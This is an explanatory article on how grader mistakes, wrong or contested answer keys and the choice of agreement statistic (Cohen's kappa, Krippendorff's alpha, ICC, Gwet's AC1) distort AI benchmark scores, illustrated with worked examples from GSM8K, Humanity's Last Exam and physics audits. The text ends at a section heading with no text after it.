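# How Grader Disagreement and Contested Reference Answers Affect AI Benchmark Scores

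## How a benchmark score is produced and where disagreement enters

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called *items*, that researchers use to measure a model's ability in an area such as school mathematics, medical knowledge or programming. The benchmark's makers supply a *reference answer*, or answer key, for each item, and a *grader* marks the model's response against it. The grader can be a person, a program or a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-producing AI system that these benchmarks test. The benchmark score is the share of responses that the grader marks as correct. Changing the reference answers or the grader can therefore change the score even when the model stays the same, although people usually read the score as a fact about the model.

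### One item from question to score

GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school word problems, follows the steps in their simplest form. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides it into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (answering short word problems) and a metric (exact match with a stored answer).

One GSM8K item asks how much four girls raised in total for a carnival. Alexandra raises 430 dollars and Kim 320 more than Alexandra; Sarah raises 300 and Maryam 400 more than Sarah. The item's writer worked out a solution and stored 2280 as the reference. A model receives the question without the reference and produces reasoning and an answer. On HELM, a public leaderboard that runs many models on the same benchmarks, a program compares the last number in the response with 2280. A match earns a mark of 1 and anything else earns 0. The score is the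 average of the marks, and HELM's GSM8K set has 997 items, so each match adds about a tenth of a percentage point.

In one benchmark question, Kim has 750 dollars, Alexandra 430, Maryam 700 and Sarah 300, for a total of 2180. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found that the reference answer is wrong because its writer added Maryam's extra 400 instead of Sarah's 300. A model that adds correctly therefore loses the point.

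Harder benchmarks require more work at the same steps. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to a set of 2,500 academic questions. Each contributor supplied a question, an answer and a written solution. The organisers tried every question on several leading models and kept only those that the models failed, which left about 13,000 after more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed these in two rounds. To score a model, OpenAI's o3-mini, another language model, compares each final answer with the reference and allows for equivalent formats, such as a decimal in place of a fraction. During the initial filtering, a question with a wrong reference answer looks hard, because any model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

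Evaluators often collect several responses per item and average the results. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol four attempts at each of the 202 text-only physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They reported a score of 47.28%, or 382 accepted responses out of 808.

### Observed and true success rates

That 47.28% is an *observed success rate*, the share of responses that the grader marked correct. The *true success rate* is the share that an error-free grader with error-free references would mark correct. Researchers can't measure the true rate directly, so they estimate it, usually by having experts re-mark some of the responses.

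Two probabilities connect the rates. *Sensitivity* is the probability that a grader accepts a response that is in fact correct, and *specificity* is the probability that it rejects a response that is in fact incorrect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use as their example an LLM judge (a language model in the role of grader) with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Suppose this judge marks 1,000 responses, of which 500 are correct. It accepts 450 of the correct ones and 150 of the incorrect ones. The observed rate is then 60% and the true rate 50%. With the same judge and other models, the error changes size and even direction:

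| True success rate | Correct and accepted | Incorrect but accepted | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 21% | 48% |
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 60% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 81% | 3% | 84% |

The judge's mistakes raise the scores of weak models, which produce many wrong responses it can accept, and lower the scores of strong models, which produce many right responses it can reject. At a true rate of 75%, the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel. The mistakes also shrink the differences between models. True rates of 50% and 90% are 40 points apart, but the observed rates are only 24 points apart.

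### Four faults behind a wrong mark

The carnival item has a *key error*, a reference answer that is wrong for its question. Key errors can carry over into later benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found reasoning errors from GSM8K and faulty keys from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, in newer benchmarks that had copied the items unchanged, sometimes across many generated variants. Reusing data is common, with 42.6% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed taking data from earlier ones.

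Other items have no single right answer because the wording is *ambiguous*. In another GSM8K problem, Ezra reads twice as many books as Ahmed in one hour; Ezra has read 300 this hour and decides to read 150 more. How many have the two read altogether? The reference answer is 675, which gives Ezra 450 books and Ahmed half of that. But if "twice as many" applies only to the first hour, Ahmed has read 150 and the total is 600. A strict reader could also leave out the 150 books Ezra has only decided to read, and answer 450. Rewriting the question usually removes the ambiguity. Ansari and colleagues describe a physics question about the energy of a magnetic system that did not specify how spin was measured, and two common conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. An expert added one of the conventions to the question so that it had a unique answer.

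Rewriting an item does not help with a *contested answer*, a reference answer that competent experts dispute with no agreed way to settle the matter. In one item from ThaiExam, a benchmark drawn from Thai school and professional examinations, the reader is a doctor hurrying to a badly injured patient when the national anthem begins and custom requires everyone to stand still. The reference answer is to keep running, but by a route where nobody can see. In Truong and colleagues, the reviewer writes that it is more moral to ignore the anthem and take the quickest way, and attributes the reference answer to the exam provider's emphasis on outward conformity. Truong and colleagues classify the item as ambiguous, but its wording is clear enough, and the dispute is over which norm should decide. Answers can also be contested on matters of fact. *HLE-Verified* (2026), an audit of Humanity's Last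 Exam, lists reliance on contested facts among the recurring flaws of benchmarks.

Contested answers also undermine the definition of the true success rate, which depends on an error-free reference. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that humans agree or that a protocol fixed in advance has resolved their disagreements.

In the remaining case, the question and the reference are both sound, but the *grader misapplies the reference*. In one question, twenty popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each cost a total of $7. HELM's grading program accepted 7 but rejected 7.00, even though the question gives prices to the cent. Graders can also be too lenient. On one item of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, Truong and colleagues found that any response that mentioned consulting a professional counted as correct, whatever else it contained.

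On four physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues had physics PhD students examine 250 questions on which the original graders had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. The reviewers blamed the question or the reference in 143 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in only 12. Two reviewers examined each of 196 of the questions and disagreed about the cause on 56, most often over whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. A third review settled these disagreements. The reviewers also saw a preliminary assessment written by an AI, which may have made their verdicts more alike. A larger limitation is that nobody in this exercise reviewed the 252 questions on which the graders had accepted an answer, so the counts don't show how often graders accepted wrong answers.

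### Three kinds of grader and their references

Most benchmarks compare the response with a stored answer. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed use exact matching for at least part of their scoring. A scoring program is cheap to run and perfectly consistent, but it can accept an equivalent answer only if somebody has programmed the equivalence. PHYBench, a physics benchmark, uses a program that compares the structure of two formulas. It gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. A person with the same answer key would probably see that after a line of algebra. But people are slower and less consistent, and only 13.0% of the reviewed benchmarks use human ratings.

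For programming tasks, the reference is usually a test suite. Each test runs the submitted code on some input and compares the result with the expected one, and the code counts as correct if it passes every test. The reference is therefore a partial description of correct behaviour rather than an answer. Broken code can pass if the suite omits an important case, and a test that requires a detail not specified in the task can fail code that works.

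An LLM judge reads the response together with a reference answer or a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. Bean and colleagues found LLM judges in 17.1% of benchmarks. (The percentages overlap because many benchmarks use more than one method.) LLM judges are attractive mainly because they can accept correct answers written in different forms, and the physics audit gives a rough idea of how much this helps. The reviewers attributed 88 of 130 rejections to the grader on the two benchmarks with purely rule-based programs, compared with 7 of 120 on the two whose graders included an LLM judge. The questions also differed, so the grading method may not explain the whole gap. This measure also doesn't count wrong answers that the grader accepted, so a judge that accepted nearly everything would do very well on it.

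### Bias and random noise

*Bias* is an error that persists however many items the benchmark has. *Random noise* pushes individual results up and down but averages out as the number of results grows. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its readings are consistent but inaccurate, and taking more of them will not reveal the problem.

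If the earlier judge, with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, grades a model whose true success rate is 50%, the observed rate will centre on 60%. With 100 independent items, the observed rate will fall between about 50% and 70% in 19 benchmarks out of 20, so it may come close to the true rate by chance. With 10,000 items, it will fall between 59% and 61%. Adding items narrows the range around 60% but does not move it towards the true rate. Errors in the answer key have the same effect if the additional items come from the same writers and review process, because about the same share of their reference answers will be wrong.

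One grader can cause both kinds of error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that a person gives to an item as a sum:

*label = μ + β + ρ + σ*

Here μ is the true label and the other terms are errors. The first error, β, comes from the item itself. For example, the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves any reader unsure whether the bird or the cage can talk. The term ρ is an annotator's stable tendency. In the paper's example, one annotator twice labels a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as true, and another, with less medical knowledge, twice labels it false. The last term, σ, is error from temporary lapses, such as when an annotator accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is and later, tired or distracted, denies it.

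Which of these errors averages out depends on whether the evaluator adds items or graders. If one person marks the whole benchmark, that person's leniency or strictness affects every mark, and adding items does not remove it. Adding graders reduces it, provided they do not all lean the same way. A confusing item, however, can mislead every grader. Because graders can share an error, their agreement, which Cohen's kappa and similar statistics measure, does not prove accuracy. For example, two people who faithfully apply the same wrong answer key will agree every time.

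Random grading errors do not average out when responses are marked right or wrong. If a model's true success rate is 90% and a grader reverses one mark in ten at random, the grader accepts 81 of every 90 correct responses and 1 of every 10 incorrect ones, for an observed rate of 82%. With more items, the observed rate settles near 82% rather than 90%. A model that is nearly always right has many correct responses that can be marked wrong and few incorrect ones that can be marked right, so random errors lower its score. Correcting for this shift requires an estimate of the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

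The term μ assumes one true label per item. For tasks such as spotting hate speech, where people may reasonably disagree, Chew and colleagues give a second version of the model in which the true label can vary by annotator.

### How often benchmark papers report uncertainty

Bean and colleagues studied the construct validity of benchmarks, meaning how well they support the claims that their makers base on them. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024 (from 2020 for three of the six). They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles, and used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then checked those by hand and kept 445, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark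 with results for language models.

Only 16.0% of the 445 articles, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The exact percentage is uncertain because when two people coded a random sample of 46 articles, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect. Still, the coding errors would have to be very large for the practice to be common among these articles. The full sample ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

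An error bar may not account for the grader's mistakes either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to state whether they corrected the judge's raw score and which sources of randomness an interval reflects: the choice of test items, repeated runs of the judge, the limited number of responses that experts re-marked, or some combination. For the 10,000-item benchmark above, an interval based only on the choice of items would run from about 59% to 61%, which excludes the true rate of 50%.

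## Measuring agreement between graders

Evaluators rarely know which of a grader's marks are right, but they can have a second grader mark the same responses and count how often the two match. Data on this *inter-rater agreement* are fairly easy to collect but hard to summarize in one number. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) complained in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that the literature was full of proposed coefficients and left investigators confused about which to choose. The common coefficients differ in the kinds of marks they suit and in how they account for matches that occur by chance.

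### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

*Percent agreement* is the number of matching marks divided by the number of responses. It works for any set of categories. Its weakness is that it counts matches that happen by chance, which are more common when both graders favour the same mark. Two graders who each accept 80% of responses at random will, on average, both accept 64% and both reject 4%, so they agree on 68%.

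*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Jacob Cohen, a psychologist, introduced it in 1960 for two graders who sort responses into unordered categories. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, define it as

*κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)*

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For each category, the share of items one grader put there is multiplied by the share the other grader put there, and p_e is the sum of these products. Kappa is 1 when the graders always match, 0 when they match as often as chance predicts, and negative when they match less often.

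Fleiss and colleagues give an example in which two raters sort 200 hypothetical cases into three categories. One rater's shares are 65%, 25% and 10%, and the other's are 60%, 30% and 10%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.65 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.475. The raters agree on 70% of cases, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.475) / (1 − 0.475) = 0.429, which means they achieved 43% of the possible agreement beyond chance. The variance formula in the same paper gives a 95% interval of about 0.32 to 0.53, which is wide for 200 cases.

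Plain kappa counts every mismatch equally. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses, which suits a rubric with full, partial and no marks. The same 200 cases give a weighted kappa of 0.508, but this result depends on the weights, which someone has to choose.

Kappa is also a poor measure of whether one grader is more lenient than the other, which matters a great deal for a benchmark score. Suppose two graders mark 100 responses and agree that 45 are correct and 45 are incorrect. If each accepts a different five of the remaining ten, both report a score of 50%, and kappa is 0.800. If one grader accepts all ten and the other accepts none, the reported scores are 55% and 45%, and kappa is 0.802. Kappa rises slightly because graders who accept different shares of the responses are expected to agree less often by chance.

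In *Kappa*, Di Eugenio and Glass give a similar pair of examples from language research, in which two coders label 150 uses of the word "okay" and agree on 125. Kappa is 0.67 when all 25 disagreements run in one direction and 0.66 when they split 15 to 10. *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement*, a report from the testing organisation ETS, recommends that researchers first test whether the raters use the categories at the same overall rates. On a benchmark, this means comparing the two scores before computing any coefficient.

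### More graders and missing marks

*Fleiss' kappa* handles three or more graders, provided that each response receives the same number of marks. Despite its name, it extends an older statistic, Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's kappa, as Gwet (2008) points out in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. Cohen's kappa computes chance agreement from each grader's own distribution of marks, whereas Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa pool all graders' marks. The formula has the same form as Cohen's, but observed agreement is the share of grader pairs that match on a response, averaged over all responses, and chance agreement is found by squaring each category's share of the pooled marks and adding the results.

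Suppose three graders mark ten responses. They unanimously accept five, unanimously reject two, and split two to one in favour of the other three. Every pair of graders agrees on the seven unanimous responses, and one of the three pairs agrees on each split response, so observed agreement is (7 + 3 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.80. The graders gave 21 "correct" marks out of 30. Chance agreement is therefore 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.52. Like unweighted Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa treats all disagreements as equal, however close the grades are.

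*Krippendorff's alpha* is more flexible. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, builds it from disagreement:

*α = 1 − D_o / D_e*

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the marks had nothing to do with the responses. In the simplest case in the paper, Meg and Owen mark ten items as 0 or 1 and disagree on four. Their 20 marks comprise fourteen 0s and six 1s. For two observers and two categories, the formula reduces to

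*α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)*

where n is the number of marks, d the number of disputed items, and n₀ and n₁ the numbers of 0s and 1s. The result is 1 − (19 × 4) / (14 × 6) = 0.095. Meg and Owen agree 60% of the time, which is barely better than chance for people with their habits.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders and with missing ratings, so it suits projects in which each annotator marks only part of the data. It also works for several types of data, because the analyst can replace the match-or-mismatch rule with a measure of the distance between ratings. For numeric scores, the distance is the squared difference, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2.

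The value of alpha depends on how the analyst defines the distance between scores. Krippendorff computes alpha in four ways for one table, in which four observers score twelve units from 1 to 5 and seven of the 48 scores are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the scores are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers, and 0.797 if they are treated as ratios with a true zero. An analyst who picks the distance after seeing these results can raise alpha by about 0.1. Hayes and Krippendorff nevertheless propose alpha as the standard measure, so that researchers can judge different kinds of data in the same way.

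### Numeric scores and the intraclass correlation

When graders give scores on a scale, many researchers use the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC). It rests on a simple model of a score, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply to people and language models alike. Each score is the sum of an overall average, the quality of the response, the leniency of the grader and a leftover error. The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses. For a single grader, the estimate is

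*ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1) × MS_E + (k/n) × (MS_R − MS_E))*

with n responses and k graders. The three "mean squares" measure spread: MS_I between the responses' average scores, MS_R between the graders' average scores, and MS_E in whatever remains.

If one grader scores four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 1, because it ignores the constant gap. The mean squares are 3.33 for responses, 2 for graders and 0 for the remainder, so the ICC is 3.33 / (3.33 + 1) = 0.77. The ICC is below 1 because the second grader always scores one point higher.

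That is only one kind of ICC. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, describe six forms. The choice among them depends on the statistical model and how the researcher plans to use the scores. Some forms ignore a constant gap between graders. Some describe the average of the whole panel instead of a single grader, and averaging cancels part of the error. The panel version for the two graders above is 0.87. To interpret a paper's "ICC = 0.87", a reader needs to know which form it used.

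The ICC also depends on how much the responses vary in quality. In Li and colleagues, the average scores from people and from language models differed by about 10% of the scale on two benchmarks, but the ICC was 0.905 for rating the similarity of sentence pairs and only 0.582 for rating summaries of news articles. If most summaries are of similar quality, an error of that size is large compared with the real differences between them.

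### When most responses are correct

Marks of correct and incorrect have the same problem, and it gets worse as models improve. Return to the two graders who agree on 90 of 100 responses and split the ten disputed ones five and five. In one batch they agree that 45 responses are correct and 45 incorrect. In another they agree on 88 correct and 2 incorrect. The measures come out as follows, with the ICC in its single-grader form and marks entered as 1 and 0:

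| Measure | 45 correct and 45 incorrect in common | 88 correct and 2 incorrect in common |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.885 |

In the lopsided batch, each grader accepts 93 responses and rejects 7, so chance agreement is 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.8698. That leaves at most 0.1302 for agreement beyond chance. The graders' observed agreement of 0.90 exceeds chance by 0.0302, and 0.0302 / 0.1302 is about 0.23. In the balanced batch, chance agreement is only 0.50.

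*AC1*, in the last row, is Gwet's proposed remedy. He argues that two graders can agree by chance only on responses where at least one of them is guessing, and that kappa goes wrong by treating every mark as a possible guess. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement in two steps. If somebody guesses between two categories by tossing a coin, the graders match half the time. The share of responses that involve guessing is unknown, so Gwet approximates it by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "correct" marks. This is 1 when the marks are evenly split and close to 0 when nearly all of them are the same. Multiplying the two gives

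*p_e = 2π(1 − π)*

For the lopsided batch, p_e is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.1302, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.1302) / (1 − 0.1302) = 0.885. With more than two categories, p_e is the sum of π(1 − π) over the categories, divided by one less than the number of categories.

The three statistics for that batch measure different things. Percent agreement is the chance that the second grader gives a response the same mark as the first, which is nine in ten. Kappa reflects how well the graders' marks separate the correct responses in this batch from the incorrect ones. They do so poorly, since of the seven responses that one grader rejected, the other rejected only two, compared with 45 out of 50 in the balanced batch. AC1 estimates how often both graders know the right mark, after excluding the responses on which they agreed by guessing.

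Gwet makes a good case against kappa, which can fall even when graders are just as accurate as before. Suppose two graders each mark 95% of correct responses and 95% of incorrect responses accurately, and their mistakes are independent. They agree 90.5% of the time, however many responses are correct. By Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.81 if half of a model's responses are correct, 0.61 if 90% are, 0.45 if 95% are and 0.14 if 99% are. Over the same range, Gwet's alternative, AC1, moves only from 0.81 to 0.89. A kappa measured on a weak model's responses therefore can't be applied to a strong model's, and a benchmark's kappa can fall from one year to the next just because models have improved.

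He also ran simulations in which 95% of cases were positive and each rater guessed on 5% of them. Kappa underestimated the true reliability by 32% to 39%, while AC1 was within 1% of it. Xie (2013) also argues that AC1 is better for unordered categories.

But the simulation shares AC1's assumptions that guesses are fair coin tosses and that every mark that isn't a guess is right. Real graders in doubt may just accept the response. Two graders who accept 93% of responses at random, without reading them, would agree on about 87%. Their kappa would be 0, as it should be, but their AC1 would be 0.85, hardly below the 0.885 of the graders in the table. Their AC1 is high because the formula treats the scarcity of "incorrect" marks as a sign that nobody was guessing, even though both graders guessed on every response.

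The argument is partly about which kind of agreement matters. In an example from Gwet, two raters sort 125 people, agree that 118 are positive, and disagree about the other seven. Agreement is 94.4%, AC1 is about 0.94 and Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet considers the low value difficult to justify, but it seems about right for someone who needs to find the negatives, since the raters never agreed on one. If a paper reports all four raw counts (both accept, both reject, and each kind of split), readers can easily reconcile the two readings and compute whichever coefficient they prefer.

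### Verbal thresholds

Many papers translate kappa into words, usually with a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. A course page, the University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, sets it beside a variant that the statistician Douglas Altman published in 1991:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | – |
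| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Very good |

Landis and Koch wanted consistent words for discussing one data set, in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had sorted the same patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for that example. The scale is awkward even for that data set. The neurologists agreed on 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients, giving a kappa of 0.208, which falls in the gap between the ranges for "slight" and "fair".

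Researchers who use alpha usually follow a stricter convention from Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis. They rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard anything lower. These cut-offs don't follow from the formula either. The two conventions can classify the same result quite differently. For example, the coders in Bean and colleagues' review had an average agreement of 0.524, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low to use under Krippendorff's rule.

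A fixed threshold also has every problem of the coefficient it is applied to. The lopsided batch of 100 responses is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. The label for the two 95%-accurate graders drops from "almost perfect" to "slight" as the model they grade improves. Sampling error can also make the label uncertain. In the example with 200 cases, the interval of 0.32 to 0.53 covers parts of both "fair" and "moderate".

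The University of York page makes the most sensible objection, that how much agreement is enough depends on how the assessment will be used. If one model beats another by 30 points, graders with a kappa of 0.5 may well be good enough to show it. A two-point lead is harder to establish, because even graders with a kappa of 0.8 can produce scores ten points apart, as in the case where one grader accepted all ten disputed responses.

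### Why agreement is not accuracy

These coefficients compare graders with each other, not with the true marks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, 8 of them with a wrong reference answer, and a model answers every item correctly. Two careful graders who follow the answer key will both accept 92 responses and reject the same 8. Percent agreement, kappa, alpha and AC1 will all equal 1, even though the observed success rate is 92% and the true rate is 100%.

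The agreement rate between two graders limits how accurate their marks can be. If each response has one true mark and the graders disagree on 10 of 100 responses, one of them must be wrong on each of those 10. At least 10 of their 200 marks are therefore wrong, and at most 95% are right. But if both graders were also wrong on all 90 responses where they agreed, only 5% of their marks would be right.

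Even independent errors leave the question open. Under the assumptions that Gwet uses, two graders with accuracies a and b agree with probability

*ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)*

because they match when both are right and when both are wrong. Two graders who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of responses. So do two graders who are each right 10% of the time. Nobody would expect the second pair among competent people marking arithmetic, but it's less far-fetched for a small group of hard items with a common trap.

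In practice, shared errors are the bigger worry, because graders often have the same training, instructions and answer key. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives the example of LLM judges with position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. If the order never changes, the bias is consistent, and a reliability analysis won't detect it. Finding such errors requires marks from somebody who doesn't share them. For an error in the answer key, that means an expert who works out the answer without relying on the key.

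### A grader's agreement with itself

*Intra-rater agreement* is how often one grader gives the same response the same mark on separate occasions. The same measures apply, with the grader's first and second rounds of marking taking the place of the two graders.

The main difficulty in measuring whether people grade consistently over time is that they may remember their earlier judgments. The neurologists in the multiple sclerosis study reviewed their own patients' records without seeing their earlier diagnoses, and Li and colleagues left about a week between rating sessions on the same items. A scoring program always gives the same answer the same score, even when that score is wrong, as when HELM rejected 7.00 for 7.

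Language models fall somewhere in between, because they normally choose each word partly at random. Evaluators can make an LLM judge more repeatable by lowering its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choice is, but this won't correct mistaken judgements. A judge's preferences can also be logically inconsistent, for example if it prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. Li and colleagues cite work by Feng and others (2025), who asked leading LLM judges to compare pairs of responses repeatedly and found that they failed to keep consistent preferences in about a quarter of the difficult cases.

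Low self-agreement limits how well a grader can agree with anybody else. If a grader reverses one mark in ten at random, it agrees with itself on 82% of responses, because its two marks match only when both or neither are reversed. A second grader who never errs would agree with it on 90%. Having a grader mark the same responses twice is an easy first check, because a grader that can't reproduce its own marks needs attention before anyone compares it with experts.

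### How the rating scale changes agreement

A small change in the instructions can also affect agreement. In a January 2026 study, Li and colleagues asked whether it matters if graders score from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. All three scales allowed fractions, so a 3.5 out of 5 could become a 7 out of 10 or a 70 out of 100 with no loss of detail. If graders only rescaled a fixed opinion, the choice of scale would make no difference.

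The items came from six benchmarks: STS-B (similarity of two sentences), ToxiGen (toxic language), MoralChoice (moral dilemmas), TruthfulQA (truthfulness), MT-Bench (quality of a chatbot's answers) and SummEval (quality of summaries). Twelve graduate students, six women and six men, rated 25 items from each benchmark on every scale, in random order. Six language models rated the same 150 items: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the much smaller Mistral 7B.

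The researchers first measured how well each model agreed with itself across the three scales, treating its scores for each item as repeated ratings. They used every item in the six benchmarks. The ICC across scales averaged about 0.95 on ToxiGen and 0.96 on MoralChoice, but 0.74 on MT-Bench, where Mistral's was 0.48. So on loosely defined tasks, changing the scale changed the models' assessments as well as the units.

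They then averaged the students' scores for each item, did the same for the models, and compared the two averages:

| Scale | ICC within the student panel | ICC within the model panel | ICC between students and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

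People and models agreed most closely on the 0 to 5 scale and least closely on the 0 to 10 scale. The high agreement figures within each panel are for averages over twelve students or six models. For a single grader on the 0 to 5 scale, the figures are roughly 0.65 for a student and 0.74 for a model. The models agreed with one another somewhat more than the students did but still differed from the students as a group, as one would expect if the models share some leanings.

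The advantage of the 0 to 5 scale over 0 to 100 is small, at 0.013. For 150 items, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval around 0.853 at about 0.80 to 0.89. The comparison between scales is somewhat more precise than this interval suggests because every scale uses the same items, but the gap is still weak evidence. The 0 to 5 scale had the highest agreement on four of the six benchmarks, while STS-B did best on 0 to 100 (0.928 against 0.905) and MT-Bench on 0 to 10 (0.570 against 0.517).

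The 0 to 5 scale produced the highest agreement with the students for GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek, tied with 0 to 100 for Llama, and did worse than 0 to 100 for Gemini and Mistral. When Li and colleagues reran Llama and Gemini at four temperatures, Gemini's agreement with the students on the 0 to 5 scale ranged from 0.782 to 0.820, a spread about three times the 0.013 gap between the 0 to 5 and 0 to 100 scales in the table. The poor result for the 0 to 10 scale is harder to dismiss, since that scale had the lowest agreement for five of the six models, but the study did not test any explanation for it.

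Agreement depended far more on the task than on the scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, agreement between students and models was 0.905 for sentence similarity but between 0.51 and 0.59 for TruthfulQA, MT-Bench and SummEval. The models' agreement with one another was 0.944 when all items were pooled, but only 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on SummEval, while the students' stayed at about 0.9 on both. Li and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion" because the tasks with clear criteria raise the pooled figure. A single coefficient for a mixed benchmark can therefore hide the tasks on which its graders are least reliable.

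## Wrong and ambiguous answer keys in exam benchmarks

A wrong answer key costs a model points for correct answers, but occasionally a model's own mistake matches the wrong key and earns a point. One formula combines these effects:

*observed success rate = (1 − e)A + e·m*

Here e is the share of items with wrong keys, A is the model's accuracy on the remaining items, and m is the chance that its response matches a wrong key. Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong, and a model answers 90% of the remaining items correctly and matches 5% of the wrong keys. Its observed rate is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 81.5%.

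### How key errors limit scores

A model that makes no mistakes on the sound items scores 1 − e + e·m. With the same e and m as before, that ceiling is 90.5%. As a model gets closer to it, wrong keys account for more and more of its apparent failures:

| Accuracy on sound items | Observed success rate | Responses marked wrong | Share of those on wrongly keyed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54.5% | 45.5% | 21% |
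| 80% | 72.5% | 27.5% | 35% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 18.5% | 51% |
| 95% | 86.0% | 14.0% | 68% |
| 99% | 89.6% | 10.4% | 91% |

The last two models have error rates of 5% and 1% on sound items, but their measured error rates on this benchmark are 14.0% and 10.4%. This reduces the ratio between them from 5 to about 1.35. The gap between their scores also shrinks from 4 points to 3.6, which makes it harder to distinguish from random noise.

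m depends on the kind of question. On an item with four options, a model matches a wrong key only by choosing that one wrong option. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, and the wrongly keyed items are as hard as the rest, then m is (1 − A)/3, which is 13% for a model with 60% accuracy and 0.3% for one with 99%. Weaker models therefore regain more of the points they lose to wrong keys, and every gap between models is multiplied by 1 − 4e/3 instead of 1 − e. When the model has to write its own answer, m is usually close to zero, unless the model tends to make the same mistake as the question's writer.

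A model can also match a wrong key because it saw the benchmark during training. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an audit of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, treats correct marks on faulty questions as possible evidence of memorisation. Memorisation can reverse a ranking. If 6.5% of keys are wrong, a model that answers 95% of the sound questions correctly and matches 2% of the wrong keys scores 89.0%. A weaker model that answers 92% of the sound questions correctly, but has memorised enough of the exam to match 60% of the wrong keys, scores 89.9%.

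An ambiguous item lowers a score less, on average, than an item with a wrong key. If a question has two reasonable readings and the key fits only one, a careful model may choose that reading about half the time. A perfect model would then score about 95% on a benchmark where 10% of items are ambiguous and the rest have no faults. The loss also varies from run to run if the model switches between readings.

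### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong keys

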